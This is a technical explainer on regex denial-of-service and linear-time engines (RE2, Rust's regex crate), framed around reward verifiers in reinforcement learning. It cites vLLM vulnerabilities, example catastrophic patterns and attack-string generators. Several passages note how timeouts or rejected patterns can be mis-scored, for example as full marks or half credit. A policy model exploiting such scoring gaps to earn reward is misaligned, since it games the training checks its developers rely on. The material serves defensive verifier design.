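# Linear-time regex engines and timeout scoring in reward verifiers

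## How a regex check can stall a reward verifier

A regular expression, or regex, is a short formula that describes a set of strings. For example, the pattern `[0-9]+` describes every run of one or more digits. Programs use regexes to search text, validate it and extract pieces of it, and every mainstream programming language supplies an engine that does the matching. Programmers often call the string being searched the haystack. Most searches finish too quickly to notice, but some combinations of pattern and haystack keep certain engines busy for hours or years. An attacker can freeze a server by submitting such a combination, an attack known as regular expression denial of service (ReDoS).

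The same weakness matters when training language models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model, called the policy, receives a prompt *x* and writes an output *o*, and the checking program, called the verifier, computes a reward *r*(*o*; *x*). *Replacing Multi-Step Assembly of Data Preparation Pipelines with One-Step LLM Pipeline Generation* (2026) defines this reward as a number from 0 to 1. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), draws several outputs for the same prompt and computes an advantage for each, which is its reward minus the group's average, rescaled. Computing the average requires every reward in the group, so a single check that never returns holds up the whole group.

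Many verifiers run regexes over text the policy wrote. A check stalls when it hangs or ends only because it hit a limit on time, memory or steps.

### How a backtracking engine matches

*SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar et al., 2025), a review of the ReDoS literature and the major regex engines, traces most engines to one of two designs. A backtracking engine tries one alternative at a time and returns to an earlier choice when the current one fails. The other design, which Ken Thompson proposed in 1968, tracks every state the match could be in, so it never has to go back. Backtracking became common partly because it makes it easy to add features such as backreferences, which must match the same text that an earlier part of the pattern matched.

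The standard example of a bad pattern is `^(a+)+$`. The `^` stands for the start of the haystack and the `$` for its end. Between them, `a+` matches one or more letters *a*, and the outer plus sign repeats that group one or more times. The pattern describes exactly the same strings as `^a+$`, but the engine has many more ways to arrive at a match. On the haystack `aaa!` it proceeds as follows:

1. The first group takes all three letters. The engine now needs the end of the haystack, finds `!` and fails.
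2. It returns to its latest choice and shortens the first group to `aa`. A second group takes the remaining `a`, and the engine meets `!` again.
3. It shortens the first group to `a`. The second group takes `aa`, with the same result.
4. It shortens the second group to `a`, and a third group takes the last letter. This fails too, and only now can the engine report that there is no match.

A run of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps between neighbours, and at each gap a group can either end or continue. That gives 2^(*n*−1) ways to split the run, which is four for three letters and 536,870,912 for thirty. Each further letter doubles the number, and the engine must try every split before it can report that there is no match. (It also tests for the end of the haystack after splits that stop short of the `!`, for a total of 2^*n* − 1 failed tests.) Without the `!`, the first attempt succeeds. The slow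 haystacks are therefore the ones that almost match, so a well-formed output may take almost no time to check, while a slightly malformed one may effectively never finish.

Engineers call this catastrophic backtracking. Bhuiyan and colleagues contrast `(aa*)*`, whose search time on a failing run of *a*'s doubles with each letter, with `a*a*`, whose time grows as the square of the length. At thirty characters, the first takes about a billion steps and the second takes 900. On a long model output, even quadratic growth makes the search slow enough to cause trouble.

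In their account, a ReDoS attack needs a backtracking engine, a pattern with this sort of ambiguity, and an adversary who controls the input. A policy in training can take the adversary's place just by producing many varied strings. Slow regexes caused outages at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019 with no attacker involved. Four major engines have since added defences that reduce some of the risk, though Bhuiyan and colleagues note that these do not always bring the search time down to linear.

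### When the policy writes the haystack

Reward verifiers use regexes in two settings. In one, the verifier's developers set the pattern in advance and the policy writes the text to be searched. In the other, the policy writes the pattern, and the verifier runs it on strings that should match and strings that should not.

Fixed patterns are the usual case, because a verifier usually has to find the answer before grading it. The accuracy reward in *ReasonXL* (2026) uses the last `\boxed{}` expression in the output, a LaTeX command that models conventionally put around a final answer. Other verifiers reward the format itself. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025), which trains models to write the programming language Prolog, gives 0.5 if the output matches a template exactly and another 0.5 if a regex can extract the code.

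The best-documented failure of this kind comes from vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models and serves their outputs. Some models, including Llama 4, request outside tools by writing a list of function calls in Python syntax, and vLLM's parser used one long regex to recognise these lists. The parser runs a fixed pattern over whatever a model writes, as a verifier's answer extractor does. OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, lists versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.9.0 as affected.

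The part of the pattern that describes a call's arguments is `([a-zA-Z]+\w*=.*,\s*)*`. It matches a name, an equals sign, any text, a comma and optional white space, with the whole sequence repeated any number of times. The problem starts with `.*`, which can also match commas, parentheses and further arguments. The full pattern nests this repetition inside another that repeats whole calls.

OSV's *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025), the fuller advisory on the same flaw, gives timings for input strings that start with `[A(A=` and then repeat an eight-character unit made up of a tab, `)A(A=,` and another tab. None of these strings matches the regex.

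| Length of haystack (characters) | Time to report no match (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 22 | 0.0000 |
| 38 | 0.0010 |
| 54 | 0.0250 |
| 70 | 0.5185 |
| 86 | 13.2703 |
| 102 | 319.0717 |

The running time grows at this rate because of the pattern. At each closing parenthesis, the engine can treat the parenthesis as part of an argument's value and continue, or it can end the call there. There are four ways to end the call, because the comma and two tabs before the parenthesis can be split differently among the neighbouring subpatterns. Each unit therefore has five options, and each row of the table adds two units, so the number of combinations grows 25-fold from one row to the next. The measured times grew by factors of 21 to 26. On that trend, a haystack of 134 characters would take more than two days.

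An ordinary call, not just a deliberate attack, can stall the check if it stops before its closing parenthesis, as routinely happens in training when an output reaches its length limit. Each comma between two arguments can either end an argument or belong to the value before it, so every further argument at least doubles the number of possible readings, all of which fail without a closing parenthesis.

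On a server, a request stuck in the regex ties up memory as well as the processor. The memory that the model used for the request, usually on the graphics card, stays occupied, so a few stuck requests can leave too little for the rest.

vLLM's developers repaired the parser by switching to a different Python library, named regex, "to prevent catastrophic backtracking", according to the release notes in *pypi vllm 0.9.0*. The parser's source code in the repaired version still contains the old pattern, character for character. The new library also backtracks, but it handles this input better. OSV describes the improvement as going from O(2^N) to O(N²) and warns that the regex "may still be problematic". The parser had little need for the pattern anyway, because Python's own syntax parser checks whether matching text really is a list of calls, and the code for streamed output skips the pattern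 altogether.

A companion advisory, OSV's *GHSA-j828-28rj-hfhp* (2025), describes a case closer to a reward verifier. It lists several more risky patterns in vLLM, including `\{.*\}`, which extracts JSON (a common data format) from a model's output so that a benchmark can check whether it is correct. This pattern has no nested repetition, but it is still slow on text made only of opening braces. The search starts at the first brace, runs to the end without finding a closing brace, then starts over at the second, and so on. With 50,000 braces, this takes more than a billion steps. The advisory recommends limiting the length of the text and finding the braces with a plain string search.

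### When the policy writes the pattern

Reinforcement learning for regex writing predates the current interest in verifiable rewards. The task was to turn an English description, such as "lines that contain a number", into a pattern. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Regex Synthesis Framework via Neural Example Splitting* (2022), a 2016 model called Deep-Regex learned from 10,000 pairs of descriptions and patterns and could produce only patterns similar in form to its training data. Imitation was a poor objective because many different patterns describe the same strings.

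*SemRegex* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) rewarded patterns for their meaning. Its main check converted the model's pattern and the reference pattern into deterministic finite automata (DFAs), state machines that are in exactly one state at a time, and tested whether the two accept the same strings. It also used test strings as a substitute for the full comparison. The DFA comparison never runs the pattern in a backtracking engine, but it can still be slow. Deciding whether two patterns are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every pair. *SoftRegex* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2019) replaced the exact comparison with a neural network that estimates how similar two patterns are, and cut training time by a factor of at least 3.6. The time spent computing rewards was thus already a practical concern. *TransRegex* (2020) added a reward of 1 for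 any valid pattern, which `^(a+)+$` would earn.

The modern successor is a set of training tasks in *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025). In one task, the policy sees a list of positive strings and a list of negative strings, and must write a pattern that matches every positive string and no negative ones. The score rewards perfect classification and favours shorter patterns among the perfect ones, but it does not take speed into account. `a+` therefore scores slightly higher than `(a+)+`, but only when both classify every string correctly.

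A verifier of this kind runs failing searches by design, because a good pattern must fail on every negative string, and failing searches are the slow ones. The patterns that cause trouble also look natural. For example, `^(\w+\s?)+$` is a reasonable first attempt at "one or more words with spaces between them", but because the space is optional, the engine can split a single long word in as many ways as the run of *a*'s above. How much this matters depends on the length of the test strings. The examples that Lacombe and colleagues print are only a few characters long, too short for the doubling to cause a problem. A companion task is more exposed, because a generator produces a random pattern, possibly with nested repetition, and the policy writes a string of any length to match it.

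Telling the policy to avoid nested repetition would not solve the problem, since some tasks call for it. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) prompted language models, without training them, to infer patterns from labelled strings, and a checker returned examples of each mistake. Their measure of difficulty includes how deeply the target pattern nests one repetition inside another. At a depth of four, the checker's examples and a cycle of revision raised the success rate from 3.2% to 38.1%, and a stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, reached 85.7%. A policy that gets better at such tasks will write more nested repetition, which is the construct most likely to stall a backtracking engine. Liu and colleagues avoided this danger by comparing automata, as Zhong and colleagues had done.

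A pattern can stall a program even before matching begins. vLLM lets users supply a regex that the model's output must follow, and compiles it first. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) reports that, in every version before 0.24.0, `(a+)+b` passed all of vLLM's checks and hung the worker process during compilation. A time limit on matching alone would not have prevented this. GitLab blames an explosion in the number of DFA states, but this pattern describes a run of *a*'s followed by a *b* and needs only a handful of states, so the fault may lie in how the compilers build the automaton.

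### What to do with a check that does not finish

In both settings, the developers of a verifier must work out whether they can make the check finish on any output the policy writes, and what reward to assign if it doesn't finish.

Adding a time limit to a regex check can accidentally determine how a timeout is scored. In a later version of vLLM, the developers added a time limit to the tool-call regex. When the limit expires, the code logs a warning and returns the model's output as ordinary text, as it does when the pattern fails to match. This is a sensible default for a chat server, where the worst outcome is that a user sees a raw function call. In a verifier, the same code would treat a timeout as a failed match. A stall would then earn nothing if the pattern looks for a correct answer, but full marks if it looks for forbidden text and the reward depends on finding none.

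## RE2: following all alternatives at once

One way to make a regex check finish is to run it on an engine that cannot backtrack catastrophically. The best known is RE2, which Russ Cox wrote at Google. In the summer of 2006, Cox was building Code Search, a service that let anyone on the internet search public source code with a regex. The first plan was to use PCRE, a widely used C library for Perl-style regexes. But PCRE backtracks, so any visitor could have tied up a server with a bad pattern.

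Google also worried about memory. According to its *RE2* (2010), the blog post announcing the engine's open-source release, the company's servers were multithreaded C++ programs in which every thread had a fixed-size stack, the memory in which a program keeps track of unfinished function calls. The usual engines put no limit on their stack use, so a search could overflow the stack and crash the server. RE2 guarantees that search time grows linearly with the length of the haystack and that stack use stays fixed. The README in RE2's source code lists safety as the primary goal and describes the intended user as untrusted, which also fairly describes a policy in training.

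### Matching with a set of states

RE2 first turns the pattern into a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), a state machine that may be in several states at once. An NFA for `^(a+)+$`, the bad pattern from the previous section, needs four states:

1. Read an `a`, then go to state 2.
2. Without reading anything, go back to state 1 (the group continues) or on to state 3 (the group ends).
3. Without reading anything, go back to state 1 (a new group begins) or on to state 4 (there are no more groups).
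4. Report a match if the haystack ends here.

A backtracking engine running this machine would try the two options in states 2 and 3 one after the other. Thompson's 1968 method takes both immediately and keeps a list of all the states the machine could now be in, the live states. On the haystack `aaa!` the list develops as follows:

| Text read so far | Live states |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 |
| `a` | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
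| `aa` | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `aaa` | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| `aaa!` | none |

The first `a` takes the machine from state 1 to state 2, and from there it can reach all the other states without reading anything. State 1 is then live again, so the second and third letters produce the same list of states. At the `!`, no states remain, because state 1 matches only an `a` and state 4 matches only the end of the haystack. The search ends after a single pass over four characters.

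The method is fast because it removes duplicates from the list. After the first letter, the machine can get back to state 1 in two ways, by continuing the group or by starting a new one. What follows is the same either way, so one entry for state 1 is enough. If the list kept both copies, each would produce two more at the next letter, and the list would double with every letter, as the number of splits does for a backtracking engine. Thompson's original paper mentioned this exponential growth, as Forsyth (1993) pointed out in *regular expression search algorithm*, a newsgroup post.

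Without duplicates, the list can't have more entries than the NFA has states. Each state here has at most two ways out, so an NFA with *m* states needs at most 2*m* moves per character, and at most 2*mn* for a haystack of *n* characters. The example has five moves in all, so a run of thirty *a*'s takes 150 moves, while a backtracking engine has over half a billion splits to try.

The bound holds whether or not the haystack matches, which matters because some patterns make a backtracking engine slow even on a haystack that matches. Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, used patterns such as `a?a?a?aaa`, which have some number of optional *a*'s followed by the same number of required ones, and ran each on exactly as many *a*'s as it requires. The pattern then matches only if every optional *a* is skipped. A backtracking engine tries that possibility last, and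 Perl's engine took over sixty seconds on one such haystack.

The same idea avoids quadratic time when a match could start anywhere, as in the earlier vLLM example of searching 50,000 opening braces for `\{.*\}`. A state-set engine adds the starting state to its list before every character, so it follows all 50,000 possible starts in one pass. Variants of Thompson's algorithm are now at the core of both RE2 and Rust's regex engine, according to *RE#* (2024), a paper on a newer engine that also avoids backtracking.

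### Caching the sets in a lazy DFA

Updating the list for every character is safe but fairly slow. In the table above, the engine would do the same work for the third letter as for the second and get the same result. RE2 avoids this repetition by storing each list it builds, together with the list that follows it for each possible next character. When the same list and character come up again, RE2 looks up the next list.

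Each stored list acts as a single state of a new machine. Only one list is current at a time, so that machine is a DFA. The DFA for `^(a+)+$` has three states, one for each distinct row of the table: state 1 alone, all four states together, and no states. After RE2 has read two *a*'s, each further *a* takes one lookup.

A textbook DFA contains every state that any haystack could lead to, and for some patterns there are far too many. The standard example is `^(a|b)*a(a|b){n}$`, which matches a string of *a*'s and *b*'s if the letter *n* places before the last one is an *a*. An NFA needs only *n* + 2 states for this, because at each *a* it can both stay in its starting state and begin counting *n* more letters. A DFA is in only one state at a time, so that state has to record which of the last *n* + 1 letters were *a*'s. If two strings differ somewhere in their last *n* + 1 letters, adding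 the right number of letters to both moves that difference to the position that counts, so that only one of them matches. The DFA must therefore have been in different states after reading the two original strings. There are 2^(*n*+1) possible sequences of *n* + 1 letters, so with *n* = 20 the NFA has 22 states and the DFA has at least 2,097,152.

RE2 adds a state to the DFA only when the haystack leads to it, a technique called a lazy DFA. Each character leads to at most one new state, so a haystack of 10,000 characters creates at most about 10,000 of the two million possible states. Creating a state takes no more work than an NFA step. RE2 builds only the NFA when it compiles a pattern, which also helps prevent hangs during compilation, the stage at which `(a+)+b` hung vLLM.

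### When the cache fills up

Ten thousand stored lists can still take a lot of memory, so RE2 gives the cache a fixed budget. When the cache is full, RE2 empties it and continues from the current position. The answer stays correct because RE2 can recompute any missing state.

Some haystacks make the cache useless. A De Bruijn string contains every possible sequence of a given length exactly once, so on a pattern like the one above, almost every character leads to a list that RE2 has not seen before. RE2's tests use such a string as the worst case and require the DFA to finish the search with less memory than its full set of states would need. ROS, a robotics software project, reprints the test code in its documentation.

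In normal use RE2 would abandon the DFA well before that. If the cache fills again within the same search after fewer than ten bytes of text per stored state, the DFA stops and RE2 searches the text with the NFA. The DFA processes about 0.2 megabytes per second when it builds a new state for every byte, while the plain NFA processes about 2. Switching engines adds at most one extra pass, so the total time remains linear. The rule came up on RE2's mailing list when Dan (2010), in *DFA memory cache errors and out of memory*, asked whether warnings about a full cache meant that a match had failed in a search of 300 kilobytes of text for about 1,000 patterns. Cox replied that this was probably fine, since the memory was only a cache, and quoted a comment about the rule from the source code.

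Those speeds are from 2010, so they are only a rough guide. At 2 megabytes per second, the NFA would process a 100,000-character model output in about 0.05 seconds.

### Recovering the captured text

A verifier that extracts an answer needs the text that a capture group matched, such as the digits in `Answer: ([0-9]+)`. A DFA cannot supply this directly, because its states don't record where a group began. For a typical search, RE2 proceeds in up to three steps:

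1. A DFA reads forward through the haystack to find out whether there is a match and where it ends. If there is none, the search is over.
2. A DFA for the reversed pattern reads backward from that point to find where the match starts.
3. The NFA reads the matched text again. This time each live state carries its own record of where the groups began and ended.

The third step is the slow one because the engine has to copy these records, but it runs only on the matched text. In a 20,000-character output that contains `Answer: 42`, the NFA reads ten characters.

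When two routes lead to the same state, the NFA keeps the record for the route a backtracking engine would have tried first. By default, RE2 therefore returns the same match as Perl, with a few documented exceptions, so switching a verifier to RE2 will usually leave its extracted answers unchanged.

For small patterns and short texts, RE2 replaces the NFA with a backtracking search, which is faster. Unlike an ordinary backtracking search, this one uses a bitmap to mark every combination of state and position it has tried. Backtracking is safe here because the search never tries the same combination twice. For `^(a+)+$` on `aaa!`, there are four states and five positions, so the search ends after at most 20 attempts. RE2 uses this method as long as the bitmap fits in 32 kilobytes.

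### Limits on patterns from strangers

Even when search time is bounded, a stranger can submit a pattern so large that compiling it exhausts the machine. RE2 therefore gives each pattern a memory budget, which covers both the compiled pattern and its DFA caches. The default is 8 mebibytes (MiB), up from 1 megabyte in 2010. Two thirds of the budget goes to the forward version of the pattern and one third to the reversed version. According to the header comments in *re2 0.0.11*, a package for calling RE2 from Rust, the forward version splits its remaining memory between two DFAs, so each can use a little under 2.7 MiB by default.

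If the forward version of a pattern does not fit in the budget, RE2 rejects the pattern with the message "pattern too large - compile failed". If only the reversed version does not fit, RE2 accepts the pattern and uses the slower NFA where it would have needed that version. If the budget runs out during a search, the search slows down but still returns the same result.

RE2 also limits counted repetition. Its parser rejects any count above 1,000, and it multiplies nested counts, so it also rejects `(a{32}){32}`, which means 1,024 copies of *a*. Go's regex engine has the same cap. Rob Pike, one of Go's designers, explained in *Why the limit on regex repeat is 1000?* (2021) that an automaton can implement a repetition only by literally repeating the expression. The cap does not affect ordinary `*` and `+`, which are loops in the automaton. RE2 also rejects backreferences and lookaround, because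 it excludes features that are known to work only with backtracking.

A verifier written in C++ can wrongly treat a pattern that RE2 refused as one that simply didn't match. When RE2 refuses a pattern, the program keeps running, but the pattern object's `ok()` function returns false and its `error()` function returns the reason. If the program runs the pattern without checking `ok()`, RE2 logs an error and returns false, which is also the result for "no match". Suppose a verifier asks the policy for a pattern that separates positive from negative strings and gives partial credit for each string it classifies correctly. A refused pattern would receive half the credit on a balanced set, because the verifier would count every negative string as correctly rejected.

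### What it costs on ordinary patterns

RE2 gives up some speed on easy searches in exchange for its guarantee. A backtracking engine is quickest when the first option it tries is usually the right one. RE2 follows all the options every time, so it also does work on ones it doesn't need. Regular-Expressions.info's *RE2 Regular Expressions* describes this as trading "some matching speed for a guaranteed failure speed".

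In benchmarks from the 2010 release, RE2 took three to four times as long as PCRE 8.01 to compile a pattern, a difference of 5 to 10 microseconds. It used about 10 kilobytes per pattern, compared with about half a kilobyte for PCRE. The two ran at about the same speed when checking only whether the text matched.

When extracting groups, RE2 kept pace with PCRE on patterns such as `([0-9]+)-([0-9]+)`, where the next character always determines which option to take. It ran at about half PCRE's speed when the pattern was ambiguous and the match short, and considerably slower when the match was long. A format check that captures a whole chain of reasoning with `(.*)` is likely to fall into the slowest category. According to a comment in RE2's header file, also in the ROS documentation, extraction can be slower than in PCRE, but failed matches run faster. A verifier that only checks whether the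 format is right can avoid most of the slowdown by not extracting groups.

For most reward checks these differences hardly matter, because generating the output takes far longer than searching it. They can matter for large patterns, because linear time means linear for a fixed pattern, and the time per character still grows with the number of states. RE2 accepts `^(a|b)*a(a|b){999}$`, which has about a thousand states, and on a random mix of *a*'s and *b*'s roughly half of them are active at a time. The DFA cache doesn't help here, so searching a string of 100,000 letters takes about 50 million state visits. The search will finish, but a policy that writes its own patterns can still make some checks take hundreds of times longer than others.

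### Calling RE2 from Python

Most reward verifiers are Python programs, and Python's built-in `re` module backtracks. The official RE2 wrapper is a package named `google-re2`. An older package simply named `re2` comes from other developers, who no longer maintain it. After installing `google-re2`, a program imports it as `re2` and calls it much like the built-in module:

```python
import re2

try:
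    compiled = re2.compile(pattern)   # the policy wrote this pattern
except re2.error:
    ...                               # refused: choose a score here
else:
    matched = compiled.fullmatch(text) is not None
```

The Python wrapper raises an exception when RE2 rejects a pattern, so a Python verifier is less likely than a C++ one to treat a rejected pattern as a failed match. It could still do so if a catch-all exception handler surrounds the whole check.

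RE2's page on PyPI, the Python package index, calls the wrapper a drop-in replacement for `re` but lists some differences. Python's `\Z`, which stands for the end of the text, becomes `\z`, and an `Options` object replaces the usual flags. Two further differences raise no error and can silently change rewards:

- In Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of the text. In RE2 it matches only at the very end, so `^[0-9]+$` accepts `42` followed by a newline under `re` and rejects it under RE2.
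- RE2's `\d` and `\w` cover only ASCII characters, while Python's also cover other scripts and accented letters. On `José`, `\w+` matches the whole name in Python and only `Jos` in RE2.

Developers who switch an existing verifier to a new engine can catch such cases by running both engines on a sample of stored outputs, with a time limit on the old one, and comparing the rewards.

The wrapper also keeps the 128 most recent patterns in memory. At up to 8 MiB each, they can take up at most 1 GiB per process. A verifier with a few fixed patterns will use far less. One that compiles a new pattern for every output, in dozens of parallel processes, could come closer to the maximum, and its developers can lower the per-pattern limit with the `max_mem` option.

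## Rust's regex crate: limits on pattern size

Rust's standard regex engine is a library, or crate, named regex. It works much like RE2, including its use of a lazy DFA, and likewise rejects backreferences and lookaround. Its documentation explains when a linear-time search can still be slow, which is mostly when the pattern comes from an untrusted source, such as the policy in a reward verifier.

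According to the docs.rs documentation page *Crate regex*, a single search takes at most O(*m*·*n*) time, where *m* is the size of the pattern and *n* is the length of the haystack in bytes. In a verifier with a fixed pattern, *m* is constant, so the bound depends only on the output's length. If the policy writes the pattern, it also controls *m*.

The limit applies to a pattern's size after the engine has expanded every counted repetition. The documentation gives the example `a{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}{5}`, which is equivalent to `a{15625}` because each `{5}` multiplies the number of *a*'s by five. That pattern is only 19 characters long. With four more `{5}`s, it would be 31 characters long and expand to almost ten million *a*'s.

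Rust's regex crate limits the size of the compiled pattern. RE2 instead multiplies nested counts, and it rejects this pattern because the product exceeds its cap of 1,000. Capping each count separately would not help, because no count in this pattern is above five.

### Where the size limit applies

The crate compiles a pattern in three stages:

1. The parser turns the text into a syntax tree. The tree for the example is tiny: one letter inside six repetitions.
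2. The crate translates the tree into an intermediate form called the HIR and looks up character classes. A `\w`, for instance, becomes a table that covers about 140,000 letters, digits and other word characters from many scripts. Counted repetitions stay unexpanded.
3. The crate builds an NFA from the HIR. Only now does it write out the copies, so `\w{5}` becomes `\w\w\w\w\w` and the example becomes a chain of 15,625 *a*'s. The size limit applies at this stage, and compilation fails if the NFA exceeds it.

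In the first two stages, memory use grows in proportion to the length of the pattern's text, although character classes can make the second stage use a lot of memory per character. Capping the text's length therefore controls memory use in these stages, but the third stage needs the size limit. The size limit also bounds compile time, which is at most O(*m*), where *m* is the expanded size, and search time, which is O(*m*·*n*).

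A program sets the limit with `RegexBuilder::size_limit`. The default stops the most extreme patterns but, according to docs.rs, still allows some that run more slowly than one might expect. Counted repetitions of large character classes are a common cause. For example, `\w{100}` contains a hundred copies of the table for `\w`, while `[0-9A-Za-z_]{100}` matches the same strings in plain English text with a much smaller NFA.

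When a pattern fails to compile, Rust returns an error that the program must handle before it can search, so it is harder than in C++ to mistake a rejected pattern for a failed match. The documentation's examples handle the error by calling `unwrap()`, which makes the program panic, Rust's term for aborting on an unexpected error. That is reasonable for a pattern the developer wrote, because a failure there is a bug. In a verifier that accepts patterns from the policy, the same call would let a single oversized pattern crash the check.

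### Finding every match

The O(*m*·*n*) bound covers one search, but some verifiers run many searches on one output. For example, a program may find the last boxed answer by listing every match and keeping the final one. Rust's `find_iter` and Python's `findall` find matches by searching repeatedly, each time from the end of the previous match. There can be about *n* matches, and each search can read to the end of the output, so the worst case is O(*m*·*n*²).

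The documentation illustrates this with the pattern `.*[^A-Z]|[A-Z]` and the haystack `AAAAA`. The first alternative matches any text that ends in something other than a capital letter, and the second matches a single capital. The second alternative matches after one character, but the first has priority, so the engine must read all five letters to rule it out before it can report the first `A`. The next search starts at the second `A` and reads four letters, and so on, for a total of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 letters read. For a haystack of 100,000 `A`s, the total is about five billion.

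More ordinary patterns have the same problem. `[0-9]+(.* dollars)?` matches a number and, if the word "dollars" appears later on the same line, everything up to it. On a long line of numbers without that word, each search reads to the end of the line before returning a single number.

No engine can avoid this cost and still return the same matches. A lower-level Rust library, regex-automata, has an "earliest" mode that stops as soon as it finds any match. This restores the O(*m*·*n*) bound but can return different matches.

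A verifier that only checks whether a pattern matches should call `is_match`, which runs a single search and can stop as soon as it detects a match, without locating the match or its capture groups. On the row of *A*'s, it can stop after one letter. To extract the last boxed answer, a verifier can find the last `\boxed{` with a plain string search from the end of the output and run one regex search from there.

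### Empty repetitions that slipped past the limit

The size limit measures memory, so it controls time only when the two grow together. *Security advisory for the regex crate (CVE-2022-24713)* (Rust Security Response WG, March 2022) reports a case where they did not grow together.

The subpattern `(?:)` matches the empty string, so its compiled form used no memory, but the compiler still processed every copy. A pattern such as `(?:){1000000000}` therefore required a billion rounds of work while its measured size stayed close to zero, so the size limit never took effect. *Regexes with large repetitions on empty sub-expressions take a very long time* (2022), the flaw's entry in the RustSec database of Rust vulnerabilities, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10. The flaw affected every version up to 1.5.4, and version 1.5.5 fixed it.

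Only programs that accepted untrusted patterns were at risk. The team knew of no problem with trusted patterns, even on hostile text. It advised against blocking known bad patterns, because an attacker could write a practically unlimited number of others. A blocklist would work even less well in a reward verifier, because a policy in training constantly produces new variations.

### Attacks through counted repetition

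Most searches run much faster than the O(*m*·*n*) worst case because the lazy DFA usually needs only one lookup per character, however large the pattern is. *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful* (Turoňová, Holík and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for haystacks that defeat the lazy DFA's cache.

They focused on counted repetition. One of their examples is `%[^\x0d\x0a]{1000}`, which comes from Snort, a program that scans network traffic for attacks. The pattern matches a percent sign followed by 1,000 characters other than line breaks. Any percent sign could start a match, so the engine has to keep a separate count for each one among the last 1,000 characters. If the signs appear at irregular intervals, almost every character leads to a combination of counts the engine has not encountered before, so it has to update up to 1,000 live states, one for each count, instead of looking up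 a stored result.

Random text rarely has this effect, so the team wrote a tool, GadgetCA, to generate haystacks that do. GadgetCA builds the DFA step by step and looks for new states that combine as many different counts as possible. It also avoids completing a match, which would end the search early. The team gave it up to ten minutes per pattern and repeated the resulting text to fill about 50 megabytes.

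The main experiment used 8,099 patterns from a collection of 609,992 real-world ones, taking the supported patterns whose maximum repetition counts added up to more than 20. The team ran them on six non-backtracking engines, including RE2, Rust's crate, the search tool grep and Intel's Hyperscan, and on seven backtracking engines. On random text the same size as GadgetCA's, RE2 took 0.14 seconds on average and Rust's crate took 0.07. On GadgetCA's text, RE2 took more than ten seconds for 1,116 of the patterns and more than 100 seconds for 110. Rust's crate took more than ten seconds for 295 and more than 100 seconds for 96.

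The pattern `Oid=[^\0D\x0A]{1000}`, also from Snort, shows how the attack text works. A match needs at least 1,004 characters. GadgetCA generated lines of 1,003 characters, one too few to match, and filled them with copies of `Oid=` and an occasional incomplete copy to shift the spacing. Every complete copy starts a new count. On 50 megabytes of this text, RE2 took 228 seconds, roughly 1,600 times its average on random text, and Rust's crate took 97 seconds, roughly 1,400 times its average.

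Turoňová and colleagues found that 20% of the 8,099 patterns had a DFA with more than 1,000 states, compared with 0.04% of the 395,752 patterns without counted repetition.

The Rust documentation on docs.rs suggests benchmarking a pattern if in doubt, because one that is large enough to be slow will probably be slow on any text. These results weaken that advice, since a benchmark on ordinary text would miss most of the vulnerable patterns. Random text pushed RE2 past ten seconds on only 10 patterns, while GadgetCA's text did so on 1,116. For Rust's crate, the numbers were 70 and 295.

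The slowdown matters much less for a reward verifier, though, because a model's output is far shorter than 50 megabytes. A backtracking engine with a bad pattern might never finish searching a 100,000-character output, but at the speeds measured for the `Oid=` pattern, Rust's crate would take about 0.2 seconds and RE2 about 0.5.

High-speed network equipment can tolerate less delay. With packets of 9,000 bytes, Turoňová and colleagues slowed Snort's matching more than a hundredfold for 32 of its 1,112 patterns, and they slowed an NVIDIA regex processor by a factor of up to 2,194. Snort's developers replied that they limit the length of the text searched and use timeouts. The researchers objected that malicious content could then pass through unexamined.

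### Shorter attack strings

Su, Huang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards an Effective Method of ReDoS Detection for Non-backtracking Engines* that an attacker can seldom submit 50 megabytes at once. Their tool, EvilStrGen, generates 100-kilobyte strings, which are closer in length to a long model output.

EvilStrGen looks for a string that takes the DFA through a different state at every character and reaches a match only at the end, so the engine has to build a new state each time. Finding long strings of this kind is extremely hard in general, so the tool uses heuristics. It prioritizes characters that give the NFA many possible next states, and if it keeps arriving at states it has already visited, it backs up several steps and tries another route.

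The team tested 736,535 patterns on eight non-backtracking and eight backtracking engines. They counted a pattern as vulnerable if the engine processed less than 100 kilobytes per second, meaning one attack string took more than a second. The table shows how many patterns each tool slowed down, with Python's backtracking engine for comparison.

| Engine | Below 5 MB per second, out of 8,099 (Turoňová and colleagues) | Below 100 kB per second, out of 736,535 (Su and colleagues) |
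|---|---|---|
| Rust's regex crate | 295 | 728 |
| Hyperscan | 3 | 2,327 |
| grep | 1,181 | 3,018 |
| RE2 | 1,116 | 3,479 |
| Go's regex engine | not tested | 4,737 |
| .NET, non-backtracking mode | not tested | 23,872 |
| Python's `re` | 1,503 | 49,605 |

In the larger test, Rust's crate had the lowest share of vulnerable patterns, at about 0.1%, compared with 0.5% for RE2 and 6.7% for Python. These counts understate the difference between linear-time and backtracking engines, because a pattern that takes two seconds counts the same as one that would take years, and only a backtracking engine can take that long.

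In one of the slow searches, RE2 took 6.3 seconds to check whether a 100-kilobyte string matched `.*a.{300}`, a pattern from a real software project. A verifier with a five-second time limit would have stopped that check even though RE2 runs in linear time.

Patterns without counted repetition can also be vulnerable. One pattern for finding heart-surgery terms uses `.*` many times and leads to more than a million DFA states in RE2. The string EvilStrGen generated for it took 2.3 seconds to process. Only 86 of the 412,785 patterns without bounded counts were vulnerable in RE2, and 108 in Rust's crate.

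Large character classes made the problem worse because RE2 reads text as bytes, and most characters outside English take two to four bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding. A class that mixes characters from many scripts therefore needs many states. Su and colleagues found that a class of all letters and digits plus the hyphen and the space needs 1,344. When they searched for `(\W\D){5}$` anywhere in a text, RE2's DFA had 80 states for plain ASCII and 678,980 for UTF-8.

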